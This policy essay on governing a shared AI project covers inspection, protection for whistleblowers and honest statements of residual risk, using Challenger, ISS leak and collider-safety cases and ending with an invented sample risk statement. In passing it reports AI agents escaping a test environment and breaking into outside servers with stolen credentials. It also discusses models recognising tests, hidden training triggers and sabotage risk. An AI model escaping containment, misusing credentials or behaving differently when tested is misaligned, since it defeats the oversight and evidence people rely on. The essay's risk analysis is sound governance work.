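| One sponsor receives a different model | Fingerprints of the weights in use | Good |
| Network defenders copy the weights | The record of copies, kept by someone else | Fair |
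| An agency exaggerates a rival's progress | A second agency's assessment, or later events | Fair, but often too late |
| Someone trains in a hidden trigger | Inspection of training data and changes | Poor |
| An agency secretly directs an employee | The employee, or a defector | Poor |
| The host taps a cable outside the building | Almost nothing inside the project | Very poor |

Inspectors should match each account to a person instead of sampling what users ask. If an agency hid 200 forbidden requests among 100 million in a year, inspectors who checked 10,000 at random would have only a 2 percent chance of finding one. Strong encryption between the sponsors and the data centre would make tapping the cable much less useful, but the host could still see when and how much each sponsor used the model.

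UNSCOM's outside supporters learned about the eavesdropping in Iraq about three years after it began, and Crypto AG's customers learned that the CIA and BND had bought the company fifty years after the purchase. In both cases the information came from people with inside knowledge who talked to journalists or leaked documents, not from an inspection. A shared project will probably depend on such people too, so it should give them a way to report concerns before they go to the press. Staff who tell the joint inspector about a secret approach from an intelligence agency should keep their jobs even if their own government withdraws their clearance, and the other sponsors should agree in advance to offer them residence.

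## Reporting honestly the risk that remains

When the council votes to use a model, it accepts the residual risk on behalf of millions of people who never saw the evidence. They can judge that decision only if the council tells them what risk it accepted. A statement of residual risk should cover six things.

| Part | What the reader should learn | Wording that avoids the question |
|---|---|---|
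| Harm | What could happen, to whom, and how badly | "Potential misuse" |
| Likelihood | A range of estimates, or why nobody can give one | "Minimal risk" |
| Evidence | Which tests and records support the estimate | "Extensive testing" |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the evidence to count | None given |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why | "After thorough discussion" |
| Acceptance | Who voted for it, on whose behalf, and until when | "The project has approved" |

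Sometimes nobody can estimate how likely a harm is. Saying so is more useful than writing "minimal risk", which readers would take to mean that somebody had measured the risk and found it small.

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

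The accident came on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.025 percent if it is 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, so the engineers' estimate was close and, if anything, slightly optimistic.

Estimates for the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, differed just as much.

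| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the responsible NASA centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's, so the split wasn't simply between engineers and managers. The lowest risk estimates came from the manufacturer's engineers and NASA's managers, the two groups with the most to lose from a high estimate.

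Feynman based his estimate on the Shuttle engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, the equivalent of one engine flying 500 missions, and had failed seriously about 16 times, though only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, a rate of one per 500 missions for each engine. NASA's managers had argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

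Managers also treated past luck as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, once to a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others. An AI project would make the same mistake if its model broke out of a test environment, staff caught it in time, and managers then cited the episode as evidence that the precautions worked.

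The evening before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather because the rings might not seal. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. In a shared project, the statement should include any dissent in the dissenters' own words, so that the people who vote see it even if a manager disagrees with it.

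Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep its funding, or may have believed it because they hardly talked to their engineers. Sponsors can't easily tell from outside which explanation is right. In either case, they would have learned a good deal by asking the managers and the engineers for separate estimates.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI researchers differ only in degree from the Shuttle's engineers, who might seem to have had hard data that AI researchers lack. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement. This argument is fair, because a council that refuses to vote until it has firm numbers is still choosing to wait.

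### When two partners can't agree on the danger

The partners in the International Space Station have argued for years about a leaking tunnel, and a single estimate of the risk would not have helped them. The tunnel connects Zvezda, a Russian module, to a port for cargo ships, and air has leaked through small cracks in it since 2019. *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* describes the two sides' positions in November 2024. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed metal fatigue caused by tiny vibrations and considered the tunnel safe. NASA suspected several causes acting together, feared a catastrophic failure, and had given the leaks its highest risk rating. Bob Cabana, who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, said neither side could prove its view to the other.

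They did agree on a precaution, and the crew closed the hatch between the Russian and American segments whenever cosmonauts opened the tunnel. The two sides' joint safety commission also recommended bringing in outside experts.

By April 2026, sealant had stopped the leaks and engineers had narrowed the likely causes to two, according to SpaceNews' *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*. The agencies still disagreed about how serious a failure would be. In August 2025 they had signed a protocol to keep the tunnel at lower pressure when not in use, but Cabana said the station's operators did not always follow it.

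The leak came back in the first week of June 2026, at two pounds of air a day. Roscosmos decided to cut away a bracket so that cosmonauts could reach a suspected crack. NASA thought the method might endanger the structure around it and told five crew members to shelter in their SpaceX capsule. Roscosmos then put off the repair. Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026) reports that Roscosmos had insisted there was no threat. Gizmodo, citing Ars Technica, reported that Russia later told NASA it would stop using the tunnel altogether.

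In August a NASA official, Dana Weigel, said that Russian patches had sealed the leak and that it had not returned, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА рассказало об отсутствии утечек воздуха на российском сегменте МКС* (2026). But another NASA official had told Congress much the same in March, ten weeks before the leak came back. A finding of no leaks describes the tunnel on the day someone checks it, and doesn't show that anyone has understood the cracks.

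The public evidence doesn't show which agency is right about the danger. NASA's caution still seems sensible, because sheltering for a few hours is a small burden and a sudden failure could kill people. Sponsors of an AI project could likewise agree on a precaution without agreeing on how likely the disaster is. Their statement should then give both positions and report whether people take the precaution, since the station's operators sometimes ignored the pressure protocol during the months it existed.

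An incident on the station also shows that early figures can be wrong. On 29 July 2021 a newly docked Russian module, Nauka, fired its thrusters by mistake and turned the whole station. NASA first said the station had swung by 45 degrees. A few days later Zebulon Scoville, the flight director on duty, told the *New York Times* that it had turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. NASA maintained that the crew had never been in danger, which may well be true, because the station turned slowly.

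An early mistake like this is understandable, since controllers were busy stopping the rotation. But the public learned the larger figure from an interview. A shared project's first report of an incident should give the time of each measurement and how far off it might be. The project should publish corrections in the same place, so that people don't have to learn of them from a newspaper, and leave the old figures visible.

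### How physicists judged their colliders

Particle physicists have had to consider a much larger harm than the loss of a spacecraft. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its RHIC collider in 2000, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. They thought the collisions might create a lump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more of itself, or change empty space into a different state in which nothing could live. When CERN was preparing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), critics worried mainly that it might create black holes.

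Physicists' main answer was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider produces, and the Moon and the stars are still there. A 1999 analysis based on this argument put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined how far such figures can be trusted. The 1999 analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure. Similar arguments relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems because anyone who can ask whether planets survive lives on one that has. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005,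 five years after RHIC began running. Their corrected figure was even lower than the old one, below one in a trillion a year.

The LHC had a better case, because its defenders gave several arguments, each covering a possible failure of the one before it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that small black holes would evaporate at once. If some lasted, they would probably keep an electric charge, and any dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would already have got stuck in the Earth and destroyed it. If they had no charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

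The choice of reviewers was less convincing. Four of the five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety for CERN in 2008 were on CERN's staff, including Mangano. Outside scientists who advise CERN's council then endorsed the group's report. Only physicists could follow the calculations, but CERN could have asked physicists who had no stake in the LHC starting up. Ord and colleagues also wanted people from other fields, since physicists have no special knowledge of how often arguments fail or how much risk the public should bear.

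*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes physicists for never publishing odds for a black-hole disaster, although Mangano gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The criticism about openness is reasonable, but publishing that number would have helped very little, because nobody's argument has so small a chance of being wrong.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

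Ord and colleagues express this as a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

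| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total, for a report that claims one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The totals would hardly change if the report had claimed a risk of one in a trillion. Once a claimed risk is very small, sponsors learn more by asking how the argument could fail than by requesting a more precise figure.

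The formula can't supply the two numbers that matter most. To gauge the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other fields. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Hospital staff get between 1 and 2 percent of drug doses wrong. These figures suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance of a flaw, but medical papers and drug charts differ greatly from collider physics, and even more from AI. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed. Most flawed arguments that a machine is safe probably still reach a true conclusion.

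The formula also doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. For illustration, the paper sets a limit of 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC and assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. Choosing a different limit would change this threshold, even if the physics stayed the same.

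Critics reply that reasoning like this would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the worry about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because people in the field claim risks that are far from tiny.

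The formula therefore makes less difference for AI than for colliders, but it still matters. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if a safety case is sound and 1 percent if it has a serious flaw, and there is a 10 percent chance that it has one. The total risk is about 1 in 900, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. A shared project could replace the guessed 10 percent with a figure based on its own record. If three of its last 20 safety cases turned out to have a serious flaw, 15 percent would be a reasonable starting estimate.

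A second argument helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed once in a million times. But if half of each argument's chance of failing comes from relying on the same test, both will fail about once in 2,000 times, so the second argument only about halves the risk. This is a problem for AI because a model that recognises tests could spoil both the evidence that it is harmless and the evidence that its safeguards work.

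Ord and colleagues recommend two teams, one that tries to assess the risk objectively and another that tries to show that the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism between them. Feynman saw a similar approach work at NASA, where an independent group checked the Shuttle's flight software the way a suspicious customer would. He thought the software was held to much higher standards than the engines and boosters. In a shared project, the joint testing team could assess the risk, and a small group from outside the sponsor states could try to show that the danger is real.

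### AI risk reports in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, AI companies mostly reported danger through "system cards" or "model cards", documents that list a new model's test results. They sometimes published these late. Google, for example, published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Even with a good card, readers had to work out for themselves how much danger the test results implied.

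In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that its model might secretly work against the people using it. The company set out its argument and assumptions, and concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a non-profit evaluator, read a fuller version than the public did and published its own review, agreeing with the conclusion but not with every argument for it. Sponsors of a shared project should want the same kind of outside review, because an outsider's agreement means more when the outsider also publishes objections.

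The phrase "very low" is too vague. Anthropic used almost the same words in February 2026 for a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Both judgements may have been right, but the phrase would still fit if the risk had grown tenfold between them. One reader may take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. A rough range, with the names of the people who gave it, would be easier to check later.

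Lawmakers have started to require reports. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models, including why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary of that report, or nothing.

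The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI as a whole, so no council could use it to approve a particular model, but it is a good example of how to report disagreement. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The 2025 edition gave no single probability that people would lose control of AI. It explained that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

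None of these documents does much to answer the last question in the table, which is who accepted the risk and for whom. In a company, a few executives usually accept it. A shared project can do better because governments vote. But a stolen or badly behaved model could also harm people in countries that had no vote, and the statement should make this clear.

### How staff reach outsiders

Outside evaluators depend on the people who work on a model to explain what they have seen. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed how badly an employer and its staff can disagree about what the staff may tell an evaluator.

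In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

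ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not describe what they had shared.

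Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, without giving further details, and that talking to METR was his job. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

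The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't explain without repeating the sensitive information, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which seems fair. OpenAI thought its rules were clear, but staff who dealt with evaluators apparently understood them differently. The company also judged the case itself. Colleagues who can't see the evidence may become more cautious with evaluators even if the dismissals were justified.

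A shared project could avoid much of this. Its evaluators work for the council and have clearance, so staff should be free to tell them anything about the model except what is on a short written list, such as the names of intelligence sources. If the director wants to dismiss someone who has spoken to an evaluator in the past year, the joint inspector should review the evidence first. The project could cut off the person's access at once and keep paying them during the review, which would take about two weeks. Some people who really did leak secrets would get two weeks' extra pay, but that is a small expense.

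Staff also need legal protection when they report a danger through official channels. US federal law protects employees of government contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending this protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This matters for AI because an engineer may have good reason to suspect a hidden behaviour without being able to show a specific danger. California's law protects some staff at AI companies, but its test is close to the federal one.

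The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. But if the Act's research exemption covered an EFAI model, an engineer worried about the model might have no breach to report. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place. EFAI's statutes could protect anyone who reports a serious danger to the inspector in good faith, even if no law has been broken.

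### Why sponsors may prefer reassurance

Sponsors have their own reasons to want a reassuring report. If serious harm happens, a minister who signed a statement putting the chance at 1 in 400 will have to explain that number, while one who signed a statement calling the risk "very low" can say that nobody could have foreseen it. A project that publishes its dangers may also look worse than competitors that publish nothing, and its opponents will quote the most frightening sentence. Managers know what their sponsors want to hear and may tell them that, as ITER's cheerful annual report for 2013 suggests.

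A more respectable argument for reassurance is that people misread small probabilities and might stop a useful project out of fear. It would be better to explain the number, including the period it covers, since a vague statement doesn't help them read it correctly. A 1 in 400 chance every three months comes to about 1 percent a year and nearly 10 percent over ten years, so a council that approves a model for three months at a time can make a considerable risk look trivial.

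The council can make it harder to soften the risk monitors' estimates by collecting them before it debates the model and sending them to all the sponsors at once. The director and the council may add a reply, but they may not change the estimates. The monitors should also predict the number of smaller incidents, which happen often enough to count. If they expect three a year and eight occur, they have probably underestimated the danger, because if three were the true average, eight or more would occur in only about 1 percent of years. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether the estimate was right.

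### When secrecy is a fair reason

The project may fairly leave information out of the public statement if it would help someone cause harm, such as a model's instructions for making a weapon, the wording that defeats its safeguards, an unrepaired security flaw, or how the project guards its weights. It should not withhold information to avoid embarrassment or losing money. The overall level of risk should almost never be secret, since knowing that experts put the chance of an accident between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50 would help a thief very little.

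When the project leaves something out of a report, it should say so where the material would have appeared. California's law lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A shared project should do the same, and should also name who decided on the omission and who has read the missing material, and set a date to review the decision.

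The joint testing team should then confirm that readers of the public version would judge the danger to be the same as readers of the full version would. If it can't, the public version should state whether the secret evidence makes the risk look higher or lower. This would be awkward, but it would reveal very little of that evidence.

### A specimen statement

In the following invented statement, the five-sponsor project wants its staff to use a new model in their own work for three months.

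| Part | Statement of residual risk: Model 4, internal use, 1 March to 31 May (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Project staff may use Model 4 for programming and AI research. Nobody else may use it, and the weights stay at the guarded sites. |
| Harm | The model could hide flaws in the project's software or help someone steal its weights. A thief could use a stolen copy to attack hospitals or power grids in any country. |
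| Likelihood | Seven monitors separately estimated the chance of a serious incident outside the project during these three months. Their answers ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, with a median of 1 in 400. These are judgements, not measurements. If the council keeps renewing the approval at the same level of risk, the median comes to about 1 percent a year. We give no figure for an incident that kills thousands of people, because the monitors know of no method they trust. They do not think it impossible. |
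| Evidence | The model did nothing forbidden in 3,000 independent test runs. It could still fail once in 1,000 uses, or 200 times in the 200,000 uses we expect. A separate safeguard caught 96 of 100 planted failures, so about eight of the 200 might get through. Most would probably be minor. |
| Assumptions | We assume that real failures are as easy to catch as planted ones, and that the model behaves in real work as it does in tests. The second assumption is doubtful. The model recognised at least one test in five, which raises the possible failures from 200 to 250. If it recognised more without our noticing, the number could be much higher. |
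| Dissent | Two of the nine testers wanted another two months of tests on realistic work. Sponsor D agreed with them. Their reasons, in their own words, are in the annex. |
| Acceptance | Sponsors A, B, C and E voted in favour on 24 February, with 88 percent of the votes. D voted against. They accepted this risk for their own citizens. People in other countries share it and had no vote. |
| Left out | We have withheld the prompts that got round the safeguards and the details of one unrepaired security flaw. All five sponsors know how serious the flaw is, and engineers from A and a delegate from B have read the details. The testers confirm that this material would not change the estimates above. We will review the decision to withhold it by 25 May. |
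| When approval ends | On 31 May, or on the day the model fails more often in real work than the tests allow for. |
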